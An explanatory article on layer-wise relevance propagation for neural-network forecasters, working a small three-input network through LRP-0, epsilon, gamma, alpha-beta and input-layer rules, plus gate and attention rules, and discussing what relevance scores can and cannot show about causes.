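# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining neural-network forecasts: what relevance scores can and cannot show

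## What a relevance score is meant to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network by dividing it among the inputs. Each input receives a number, called its relevance, in the same units as the output. For example, if a network forecasts that a share will return 2 per cent next month, one input might have a relevance of 3 percentage points and another −1. LRP then attributes a 3-point increase in the forecast to the first input and a 1-point decrease to the second, which add up to the 2 per cent.

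Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels of an image counted for or against a label such as "cat". *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from the group's institute, Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, describes later extensions to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and to several other kinds of model. In an early use in finance, Nakagawa, Uchida and Aoshima (2018) applied the method to forecasts of Japanese stock returns in *Deep Factor Model*. *Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (2019) did the same with a recurrent network, citing institutional investors' duty to explain to their customers what they buy. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) brought the method to climate research in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*,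 and knew of no earlier use in that field. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review by Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), covers applications to air pollution, river flow and the drift of Arctic sea ice.

### From inputs to a forecast

A forecaster here is a trained neural network that uses things known now to predict a later quantity or event. The simplest kind is the feed-forward network, in which numbers enter, pass through layers of small computing units called neurons, and leave as a forecast, without looping back. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron whose result is above zero is active. The output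 neuron of a forecaster usually has no ReLU, because quantities such as returns and temperature changes can be negative. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs for past cases are close to what happened, and the weights and biases then stay fixed.

A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and all its biases are zero:

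h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3)

forecast = 2·h1 − h2

The inputs might be three measures of a company, and the forecast might be its percentage return next month. For x = (2, 1, 1), the first hidden neuron's sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the second's is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the forecast is 2·2 − 2 = 2. This calculation from inputs to output is the forward pass. LRP starts from the forecast of 2 and works backwards.

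In a linear regression, reading the weights is enough to see how each input affects the prediction. The model is a constant plus each input times its coefficient, so the coefficient is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one and the others stay fixed, and it is the same for every case. Nakagawa and colleagues criticize the linear models common in finance for this, since they make each factor act on the return independently of the others. In the small network, x1 has no such coefficient. It enters both hidden neurons with a weight of +1, but one neuron raises the forecast and the other lowers it. The net effect of x1 depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on all three inputs.

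| Inputs (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | h2 | Forecast | Change per unit of x1 | Change per unit of x2 | Change per unit of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 | +3 | −3 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 6 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The changes in the last three columns hold for small movements of one input at a time. A small rise in x1 lifts the forecast in two of the cases and lowers it in the other, although the weights are the same in all three. For any one pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear formula. But two hidden neurons already allow several patterns, and real forecasting networks have hundreds of neurons or more. Higgs and colleagues trained one on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that weather scientists have long used to study chaos. The network has three inputs, three outputs, and hidden layers of 128,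 64 and 64 neurons, which gives it nearly 13,000 weights. Each step in such a network is mathematically simple, as Toms and colleagues remark, but nobody can easily deduce how the steps combine.

### Sensitivity and attribution

The last three columns of the table show sensitivities. The sensitivity of a forecast to an input is the gradient, which is the change in the forecast divided by a very small change in that input. LRP instead produces attributions, which divide the forecast itself (or its difference from some reference forecast) among the inputs.

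*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes sensitivity from attribution using a linear model whose output is the sum of each weight times its input. The sensitivity to an input depends only on its weight. A natural attribution is the weight times the input, because these products add up to the output. An input with a large weight and a value of zero therefore has high sensitivity but contributes nothing. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) adds that sensitivity analysis of a linear model gives the same result for every case, whereas an attribution changes with the case.

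At x = (2, 1, 1), the running example matches the linear formula x1 + 3·x2 − 3·x3. Multiplying each sensitivity by the value of its input gives contributions of 2, 3 and −3, which sum to the forecast of 2. The forecast is three times as sensitive to x2 as to x1, but x2 contributes only 1.5 times as much because x1 has the larger value. The units also differ, since a sensitivity here is in per cent per unit of input and a contribution is in per cent.

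Samek and colleagues also show the difference on a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map has high values on stretches of empty street. These values are correct, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score for "scooter". The LRP map has its high values on the scooter-like shapes that are actually in the picture. Neither quantity is better in general. Sensitivity is useful for judging the effect of a small measurement error, and meteorologists routinely compute it from their physical models to find out how forecast errors grow. Explaining how much each input contributed to a forecast of 2 per cent requires an attribution.

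Relevance scores can add up to the forecast and still be a poor attribution. Letzgus and colleagues point out that the scores of any method can be rescaled until they sum correctly, and that the result is unlikely to reflect what each input contributed. Bach and colleagues had given a similar warning in the paper that introduced LRP. They defined the method by a set of constraints, the main one being conservation, which requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. They then showed that scores can satisfy conservation and still mislead. In their counterexample, the output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the terms 2, 3 and −3 above, this gives relevances of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. These sum to 2 as they should, but x3 appears to support the forecast even though a small rise in x3 would lower it. LRP is a family of rules for dividing relevance,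 so the choice of rule matters a good deal.

Relevance scores are harder to interpret when a network predicts a quantity instead of a label. In the setting of Bach and colleagues, an output above zero means that the object is present and one below zero that it is absent, so zero is the point of greatest doubt and relevance is evidence for or against the object's presence. A forecast of 2 per cent, or of 15 degrees, has no such boundary. It does have a unit, which Letzgus and colleagues see as an opportunity, since scores in money or energy can be put to direct use. But they discourage applying a method built for classifiers unchanged to forecasts of quantities. Toms and colleagues, who were more cautious still, used a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. They judged it poorly suited to problems where one wants to know what lowers the output as well as what raises it,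 and trained their seasonal forecaster to predict only whether the temperature at a place would be above or below normal.

### One forecast or many

LRP explains one forecast at a time, which the literature calls a local explanation. A global explanation describes a network's behaviour over a whole dataset. To make a statement about many cases, researchers have to combine local explanations, usually by averaging, and the result then depends on which cases they choose and how they combine them.

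Toms and colleagues trained a network to recognise from a map of sea-surface temperatures whether a month belonged to El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, or to its cold counterpart, La Niña. They then computed a relevance map for each of 337 El Niño months, scaled each map so that its highest value was 1, and averaged them. The average showed relevance mainly over the tropical Pacific, as oceanographers would expect. The individual maps also showed differences between events, which the average blends together. Relevance was in the eastern Pacific for an event in 1998 and in the central Pacific for one in 1987, matching two types of El Niño that climate scientists already distinguished.

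In the running example, multiplying sensitivity by value, as before, gives x1 a contribution of +2 at (2, 1, 1) and −1 at (1, 1, 3). The average is +0.5, which matches neither case. An average can still be the right thing to report, for instance when the question is about a whole portfolio rather than any one share in it, but a reader cannot recover the individual contributions from it.

### Three questions asked of the same chart

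A relevance chart is typically a row of bars, one for each input. People read the bars to mean that momentum added a point to this forecast, that the model relies on momentum, or that momentum drives returns. These claims differ greatly in strength, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that momentum added a percentage point describes how one forecast is divided among its inputs. Checking it requires only the network, the input values and the rule for dividing the forecast, and anyone who has these can repeat the calculation. Two rules can divide the same 2 per cent forecast differently, even if the scores add up to 2 per cent under both, so the claim depends on the rule, but there is little left to dispute once the rule is stated.

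The claim that the model relies on momentum is about how the output would change if the inputs were different, so the evidence for it comes from changing inputs and running the network again. Suppose x3 in the running example rises from 1 to 4. The forecast falls by 7, from 2 to −5. Its sensitivity of −3 to x3 suggests a fall of 9, but the first hidden neuron switches off as x3 rises. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the network's output depends on. Higgs and colleagues describe the usual test, which is whether changing the inputs with high scores moves the prediction more than changing those with low scores. They caution that physical balances tie the inputs together in weather data, so altering one field alone can produce a physically impossible state of the atmosphere, and the network's response to it may mean little.

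Retraining a network on only the most relevant inputs provides another kind of evidence. Higgs and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of a network that predicts fine-particle pollution. A small subset of the inputs held about 80 per cent of the relevance, and a network retrained on that subset alone lost no significant skill. This result is useful to someone who wants a smaller model, and it shows that the retained inputs are enough for a skilful forecast. Where inputs are correlated, however, a different subset might also have been enough.

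The claim that momentum drives returns is about the world, and this is the kind of claim people are most tempted to draw from relevance charts. Nakagawa and colleagues found that company size contributed little to their forecasts and concluded that there are widely profitable opportunities in large and small stocks alike. But relevance is calculated from the forecast, without using the return the stock later earned. Toms and colleagues go further and propose, as a matter of principle, that what a network has learned can itself be the scientific result. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but their own seasonal study shows why it cannot settle whether they are true. They trained networks to infer the temperature at a site near the west coast of North America from ocean temperatures at various intervals before it, and in one variant from ocean temperatures 60 days *after* it. Relevance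 was high in that variant too, and lay mainly over the North Pacific. The later ocean temperatures cannot have caused the earlier air temperature. They were informative about it, presumably because ocean temperatures change slowly or because the same weather affected both, and an input only needs to be informative to receive relevance.

Evidence about causes has to come from outside the network, through experiments, physical theory or data in which something changed one factor but not the others. A good forecasting record does not replace this evidence. The Lorenz-63 network of Higgs and colleagues explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in its test data, but its sensitivities and attributions agreed least with those derived from the true equations in the regions where its forecasts were best.

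## How the rules divide a forecast among the inputs

LRP works backward through a trained network. It divides the forecast among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Explaining a forecast takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many inputs the network has.

### The backward pass

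A neuron's activation is the number it sends on to the next layer. Write a_j for the activation of neuron j and w_jk for the weight on its connection to neuron k. The contribution of j to k is then a_j·w_jk, and z_k is the sum of all contributions to k plus its bias. The backward pass has four steps:

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the forecast. If the network has several outputs, set the relevance of the others to zero.
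2. Divide the relevance of each neuron k among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.
3. Add up the shares that each neuron j receives from all the neurons it feeds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the layer before, until the relevance reaches the inputs.

The formula for steps 2 and 3 is the propagation rule. The simplest one, LRP-0, uses the contributions as they stand:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k

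In the running example at x = (2, 1, 1), both hidden neurons have an activation of 2 and the forecast is 2. The first hidden neuron contributes 2·2 = 4 to the forecast and the second contributes −2, so their relevances are (4/2)·2 = 4 and (−2/2)·2 = −2. The three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1 to the first hidden neuron, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4, 2 and −2. They contribute 2, −1 and 1 to the second, so its relevance of −2 splits into −2, 1 and −1.

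| Relevance arriving from | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| h2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |

The input x1 increases both hidden neurons. Because h1 raises the forecast and h2 lowers it, the two shares of relevance that x1 receives partly cancel. The input x2 receives positive relevance through both neurons because it increases h1 and decreases h2. A hidden neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the forecast and receives no relevance. At x = (1, 3, 1), for instance, h2 is zero, so all 6 points of the forecast pass through h1, and the three inputs receive 2, 6 and −2.

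### Conservation, biases and epsilon

The fractions in LRP-0 sum to one for each neuron k, provided the bias counts as one of the contributions. Each neuron therefore passes on all its relevance, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a study of a common kind of recurrent network, compare this to Kirchhoff's law that as much electric current leaves a junction as enters it. Because relevance is conserved across the whole network, a reader can treat a score as a share of the forecast.

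The inputs' relevance scores do not always sum to the forecast, however. Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, whose weight is the bias. That neuron receives relevance like any other, but it has no inputs to pass it back to. Suppose the first hidden neuron in the running example had a bias of 1. Its activation would rise from 2 to 3 and the forecast from 2 to 4. LRP-0 would give it a relevance of 6 and divide this into 4, 2 and −2 for the inputs and 2 for the bias. The final scores of the inputs would still be 2, 3 and −3, which sum to 2, and the other half of the forecast would remain with the bias.

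Some implementations leave the bias out of z_k, so its share of the relevance goes to the inputs instead. In the same example, the scores become 4, 4 and −4. They sum to the forecast of 4, but x1's score has doubled even though its value and weights are unchanged. Scores can therefore sum to the forecast even when the inputs alone don't account for it.

LRP-0 also has a numerical weakness. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, and the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. LRP-epsilon adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

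R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))) · R_k

With ε = 0.5, the two factors shrink to 16.7 and −16.5. They sum to 0.17, so the stabilising term absorbs the other 83 per cent of that neuron's relevance. If the contributions had been 60 and 40, it would have absorbed only 0.5 per cent. LRP-epsilon therefore removes relevance mainly from neurons whose inputs are weak or offset one another, and a large ε leaves only the most prominent parts of the explanation.

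Both hidden neurons and the output neuron of the running example have sums of 2. With ε = 0.5, the denominators are all 2.5, so each of the two steps keeps 80 per cent of the relevance. The scores are 1.28, 1.92 and −1.92, which are 64 per cent of those under LRP-0. They sum to 1.28 instead of 2 because the stabilising terms absorb 0.40 at the output and 0.32 at the hidden layer. An ε of 0.5 is very large for sums of this size. Arras and colleagues used 0.001 in most of their tests on text, where the loss is usually negligible. A chart of LRP-epsilon scores should still state the value of ε, since the effect of the same value can vary greatly between networks.

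### Rules that favour positive contributions

The other two main rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. LRP-gamma enlarges the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before it divides the relevance. With w⁺ standing for max(0, w), the formula is:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺)) · R_k

The sum over i in the denominator includes all the neurons that feed k, including the bias neuron. With γ = 0, this rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows, negative contributions matter less. In the running example with γ = 1, the contributions of the hidden neurons to the output become 8 and −2, and their relevances are 2.67 and −0.67. The inputs then receive 1.6, 1.2 and −0.8.

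LRP-alpha-beta separates the two signs altogether. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones:

R_j = Σ_k (α · (a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁺ − β · (a_j·w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁻) · R_k

Here the superscript minus stands for min(0, ·), and α must equal β + 1 for conservation to hold. The usual choice is α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. In the running example, h1 then receives the whole forecast of 2, and h2 receives nothing. Of the inputs to h1, only x1 and x2 contribute positively, in the ratio 2 to 1, so the input scores are 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

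| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.92 | −1.92 | 1.28 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | −0.80 | 2.00 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | 4.67 | −5.33 | 2.00 |

The network, the case and the forecast are the same in every row, but x2 has the largest positive relevance in three rows and x1 in the other two. Raising x3 by one unit would change the forecast from 2 to −1, yet someone who had only the fourth row would conclude that x3 played no part. The last row, by contrast, exaggerates the conflict between the inputs.

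Negative forecasts cause another problem, because these two rules come from image recognition, where the score being explained is normally positive. For x = (2, 1, 2), the hidden neurons contribute 2 and −3, and the forecast is −1. LRP-0 correctly assigns them 2 and −3. With γ = 1, the adjusted contributions are 4 and −3, which sum to +1 although the forecast is negative. The relevances are then −4 and 3, so the neuron that raises the forecast appears to lower it and vice versa. With γ = 0.5, the adjusted contributions cancel exactly, and the formula divides by zero. Alpha 1, beta 0 assigns the entire −1 to the neuron that raised the forecast. These problems occur only at the output neuron, because an active ReLU neuron always has a positive sum. A forecaster of returns or temperature changes can avoid them by using LRP-0 for the first step back from the output.

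### Rules for the input layer

Inputs can be negative, unlike the activations of hidden ReLU neurons. Analysts often rescale a forecasting model's inputs to have a mean of zero, which makes about half of the values negative. A positive weight on a negative input makes a negative contribution, which LRP-gamma would enlarge even though the rule is meant to favor positive contributions. The last step of the backward pass, which assigns relevance to the inputs, therefore often uses a different formula.

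The w²-rule suits inputs that can take any value. It divides the relevance of each neuron in the first hidden layer in proportion to the squared weights:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj²) · R_j

The sum over k runs over all the inputs, and the formula does not include the input values. Every first-layer weight in the running example is 1 or −1, so each input receives a third of the relevance that reaches the hidden layer, or 0.67. The flat rule divides relevance equally whatever the weights are.

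The z^B-rule uses the known range of pixel values. For an input with lowest possible value l_i and highest possible value h_i, it replaces the contribution x_i·w_ij with x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻. Suppose the inputs of the running example can lie anywhere from 0 to 4, and LRP-0 has given the hidden neurons scores of 4 and −2. The z^B-rule then gives the inputs 0.67, −0.33 and 1.67. The score of x3 was large and negative under LRP-0, but it is now the largest positive score. This is because x3 lowered h1 by only 1 when it could have lowered it by as much as 4, and the rule counts the difference as a positive contribution. The z^B scores therefore mean something different from the LRP-0 scores, since they measure each input from a different starting point. Stock returns have no natural upper limit, so anyone who applies this rule to them has to choose one, and the scores depend on that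 choice.

### When LRP-0 is gradient times input

The LRP-0 scores of 2, 3 and −3 are the same numbers that came from multiplying each input by its sensitivity. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that the two methods give the same scores for every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, and credit two earlier papers with the same result.

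The argument is short. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in some layer equals its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·c_k. This is true of the output neuron, where the factor is 1. Inserting it into LRP-0 gives, for the layer before:

R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k

The relevance in that layer is therefore also an activation times a factor, c_j = Σ_k w_jk·(a_k/z_k)·c_k. For an active ReLU neuron, the activation a_k equals the weighted sum z_k, so a_k/z_k = 1. For an inactive neuron, a_k and the ratio are both zero. These ratios are the slopes of the ReLU, so the factors follow the chain rule, and at the inputs c_i is the gradient of the forecast with respect to x_i. The relevance of each input is x_i·c_i.

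The proof also shows that dividing by small sums is less dangerous than it looks in this kind of network, because a neuron with a sum near zero also has a relevance near zero, and the two cancel. The result still holds with biases, as long as they keep their share of the relevance.

The equivalence breaks down when ε is too large to neglect, and it does not hold for LRP-gamma or LRP-alpha-beta. It also depends on the ReLU. For any other function f, LRP-0 uses the ratio f(z)/z where the gradient uses the slope of f at z. Take tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At z = 2 its slope is only 0.07, because the curve has nearly levelled off, while the ratio is 0.48. Gradient times input would assign almost nothing to whatever drove such a neuron to its limit, but LRP-0 passes on a substantial share, which is arguably an advantage. The logistic sigmoid is a similar curve from 0 to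 1, but its value at z = 0 is 0.5, so the ratio becomes very large near that point. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon concentrated relevance on a few inputs and failed to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids or with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0.

For a plain ReLU forecaster, LRP-0 scores contain no information that an ordinary gradient calculation would not provide, so agreement between LRP-0 and gradient times input is not independent evidence for either result.

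### Gates in recurrent networks

Many forecasting networks process a sequence, such as the past 24 months of data on a company, one step at a time. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) does this with memory cells. At each step, a cell multiplies its previous content by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds a new signal multiplied by an input gate. The network computes the gates from the data, so it can learn to ignore some months and retain others.

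The rules above do not cover how to divide the relevance of a product between its factors. Gradient times input does not work here because it assigns the full product to each of the two factors, which doubles the relevance. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to the LSTM results of Ancona and colleagues, who used the ordinary gradient for products. They argue that a gate controls how much information passes and is not meant to be information itself, so they propose giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

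Arras and colleagues compared the signal-only rule with three alternatives, which divide the relevance equally, in proportion to the sums that enter the gate and the signal, or in proportion to the absolute sizes of those sums. In one test, an LSTM with a single memory cell learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest, so the correct relevance of each number was known. Over 50 trained networks, the signal-only scores correlated with the marked numbers at more than 0.999, and 99.95 per cent of the absolute relevance fell on those numbers. Equal division put 54 per cent there, and the proportional rules about 18 per cent. For subtraction, only the signal-only rule and gradient times input gave the two numbers nearly perfect correlations with the right signs. In a second test, they deleted words from film reviews in order of relevance and measured how often the network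 still classified the reviews correctly. The signal-only rule identified influential words about as well as the best other methods, while deleting words by the three alternatives' scores worked little better than deleting them at random.

The arithmetic results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the network had begun to store the numbers in its gates. Another of their experiments shows what goes wrong when gates store information. An agent moves along a line on which there are coins and a moneybag, and coins count only once it has picked up the bag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the agent's moves. It stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the input gate for the coins. The signal-only rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag, although the coins were worthless without it. Equal and proportional division both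 gave relevance to the bag. Similarly, if an indicator of market stress affects a return forecast only by closing the gate on momentum, the signal-only rule will give the indicator zero relevance. A reader could easily mistake this effect of the rule for a finding about the indicator.

Forget gates affect how relevance spreads over time, because each step back through the memory multiplies the relevance by that step's forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, a signal from 20 steps ago receives only 12 per cent of the relevance of an equally strong signal today. This matches the forward pass, where the memory of the old signal fades by the same factor. Arras and colleagues also propose simplified LSTMs with the forget gate fixed at 1. Relevance does not fade in these networks, but they may need more memory cells to forecast equally well.

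### Attention in transformers

Transformers, which are used in today's language models and a growing number of forecasters, process all the steps of a sequence at once. Their input is a list of tokens, such as words or, in a forecaster, the values of one variable at one past date. For each token, the network computes three sets of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the others, and a function called the softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. As in an LSTM, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, in this case the attention weights and the values.

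Suppose a transformer attends to two past months whose values are 4 and −4, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3 − 1 = 2. Ali and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule called CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and gives all the relevance to the values. If the output has a relevance of 2, the two months receive 3 and −1. Like its LSTM counterpart, the signal-only rule, CP-LRP gives no relevance to an input that matters only by directing attention to other inputs.

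Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to close that gap. Their method gives half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the attention weight. In the example the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax to the match scores. With Z_i for a match score and A_i for the attention weight that results from it, the rule is:

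R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k))

From there, the relevance is split equally between the queries and keys. Match scores of 1.10 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the formula gives the match scores relevances of 0.82 and 0. The remaining 0.18 is lost at this step. Match scores of 2.10 and 1 produce the same weights, since the softmax depends only on the difference between them, but their relevances are 1.57 and −0.75. Relevance scores that have passed through a softmax therefore depend partly on the overall level of the match scores, which has no effect on the forecast.

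Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers to a standard spread. Doubling all the numbers leaves the layer's output almost unchanged, so gradient times input assigns them almost no relevance in total. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99 per cent for typical settings. Like Ali and colleagues, they treat the spread as a constant so that relevance passes straight through the layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP inside the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward layers between them.

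Researchers still disagree about whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMa 2, Achtibat and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 10.9 for AttnLRP and 7.9 for CP-LRP, based on how the output changes as they replace tokens in order of relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevance scores with the effect of removing one word at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation with that effect was 0.52 for CP-LRP and only 0.22 for AttnLRP, while on longer reviews the two were about equal. These results do not contradict each other, because a method can be good at ranking tokens for removal in sequence and less good at predicting the effect of removing a single token.

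You et al. raise a more basic objection to equal division, which is that the explanation depends on the order of multiplication even though the order never changes the output. For the product 2·3·4 = 24, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. They then trained a small image classifier with a simplified form of attention that has no softmax, which let them change the order of multiplication without changing the function. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents the same regrouping, so the experiment does not show how large the problem is there.

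Both approaches appear in other work from 2025 and 2026. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour, holds the attention weights constant. So does DAVE, a 2026 method that *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes alongside CP-LRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules for the positional encoding, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence, which earlier versions of LRP gave no relevance of its own. In a forecaster, position means how long ago something happened, and the network may well depend on that as much as on the observed value.

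*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) applies AttnLRP to transformers that forecast several time series together. Each token is one variable at one lag, so the scores show directly how much of a forecast the rules assign to an input such as last month's value of another series. The paper then averages the absolute scores over many cases to infer which series influence which. This inference requires strong assumptions about the data in addition to the propagation rules.

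Writing rules by hand for the many components of a new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to the elementary operations that software records to compute gradients. The method works backwards through that record and handles each operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

### Choosing a rule for each layer

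Practitioners often combine several rules in one network, mainly to reduce noise. Image networks commonly use LRP-0 near the output, LRP-epsilon in the middle layers, LRP-gamma or LRP-alpha-beta in the lower layers, and one of the special rules at the input. In deep networks, the gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs, and LRP-0 has the same problem because it equals gradient times input. LRP-epsilon removes relevance from neurons with contradictory inputs, and LRP-gamma dampens the large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel.

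Achtibat and colleagues raised the faithfulness score of CP-LRP in an image transformer from 2.5 to 6.1 by replacing LRP-epsilon with LRP-gamma. Switching from that to AttnLRP added only 0.1, so in that network the rule for the ordinary layers mattered far more than the disputed rule for attention. The researchers kept LRP-epsilon for language models, and they warn that γ needs careful tuning in image transformers.

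A simpler common practice in image recognition is to use alpha 1, beta 0 in every hidden layer, which leaves no parameter to set. For text, Arras and colleagues report good results with LRP-epsilon and a small ε, which keeps both positive and negative evidence. Forecasts of quantities usually need both as well. LRP-epsilon with a small ε is a reasonable default for a forecasting network with two or three hidden layers. The case for using LRP-gamma in the lower layers gets stronger as the network gets deeper.

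Combining rules changes the scores again. With LRP-0 at the output of the running example and LRP-gamma with γ = 1 below it, the inputs receive scores of 1.6, 2.0 and −1.6. Input x2 ranks first, as it does under LRP-0 alone, whereas x1 ranks first when LRP-gamma is used in both layers.

It is safer to fix the rules and their parameters before looking at the charts, and to publish them with the scores, than to try several combinations and keep the one whose chart looks most sensible. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attributions by eye favour those that match their own expectations, even when another attribution is closer to what the network computes. An analyst who expects momentum to matter, and tunes γ until it appears to, learns nothing about the forecaster from the result.

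## What a relevance of zero is measured from

An explanation of why a forecast is high has to state what the forecast is being compared with. A classifier's score can be compared with its decision boundary, but a return forecast of 2 per cent might be high compared with the usual 0.5 per cent and low compared with the 6 per cent forecast for another company. Samek and colleagues describe LRP as explaining why the output reached its value rather than zero, but zero is often an arbitrary point on the scale, as it is for temperature, where 15 °C is also 288 K.

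Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auction. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the comparison is with a price of zero, the bidders share the credit roughly equally, since either alone would have brought the price far above zero. But suppose the seller values the item at 1,000 and will not accept less. The amount to explain is then the gain of 100 over that value, and only the first bidder contributed to it.

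### The all-zero input

LRP-0 implies a reference even though the analyst does not have to choose one. An input with a value of zero receives no relevance, so Higgs and colleagues describe LRP-0 as measuring from an all-zero input, and LRP-epsilon as doing so approximately. For LRP-0, this description is exact in a ReLU network without biases, because the forecast for an all-zero input is zero and the scores sum to the difference between the actual forecast and that zero forecast.

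Whether that reference makes sense depends on the data. Zero rainfall is a natural reference, but the Lorenz-63 system never visits the all-zero state in its raw coordinates. Standardising an input (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) makes the mean the new zero. A company with average momentum then gets no relevance for momentum, even if the forecast is very sensitive to it. Higgs and colleagues consider this reasonable, though they caution that a state in which every variable is at its mean may never occur. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the LRP-0 scores unchanged, because the weight grows by the same factor as the value shrinks.

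### Shifting an input

Suppose that x1 in the running example averages 2 across companies, and an analyst centres it by using u1 = x1 − 2 as the first input. Adding 2 to both hidden biases keeps every forecast the same:

h1 = ReLU(u1 + x2 − x3 + 2)

h2 = ReLU(u1 − x2 + x3 + 2)

forecast = 2·h1 − h2

The company with inputs (2, 1, 1) now has inputs (0, 1, 1). Both hidden neurons still have an activation of 2, and LRP-0 still gives them relevances of 4 and −2. The first input is now zero, so it contributes to neither neuron. The biases receive 4 through the first neuron and −2 through the second.

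| First input | Its relevance | x2 | x3 | Biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 − 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The three inputs' scores now sum to zero. This is correct because the new reference, a company with x1 = 2 and zero for the other two inputs, also has a forecast of 2.

With biases in the network, however, the input scores do not always sum to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. For the company with original inputs (1, 1, 3), the forecast is −3, which is 5 below the reference forecast of 2, but the input scores are 1, 1 and −3, which sum to −1. They differ because the first hidden neuron is active at the reference and inactive for this company. LRP-0 uses the linear formula that holds for this company, and that formula would give −2 at the reference instead of 2.

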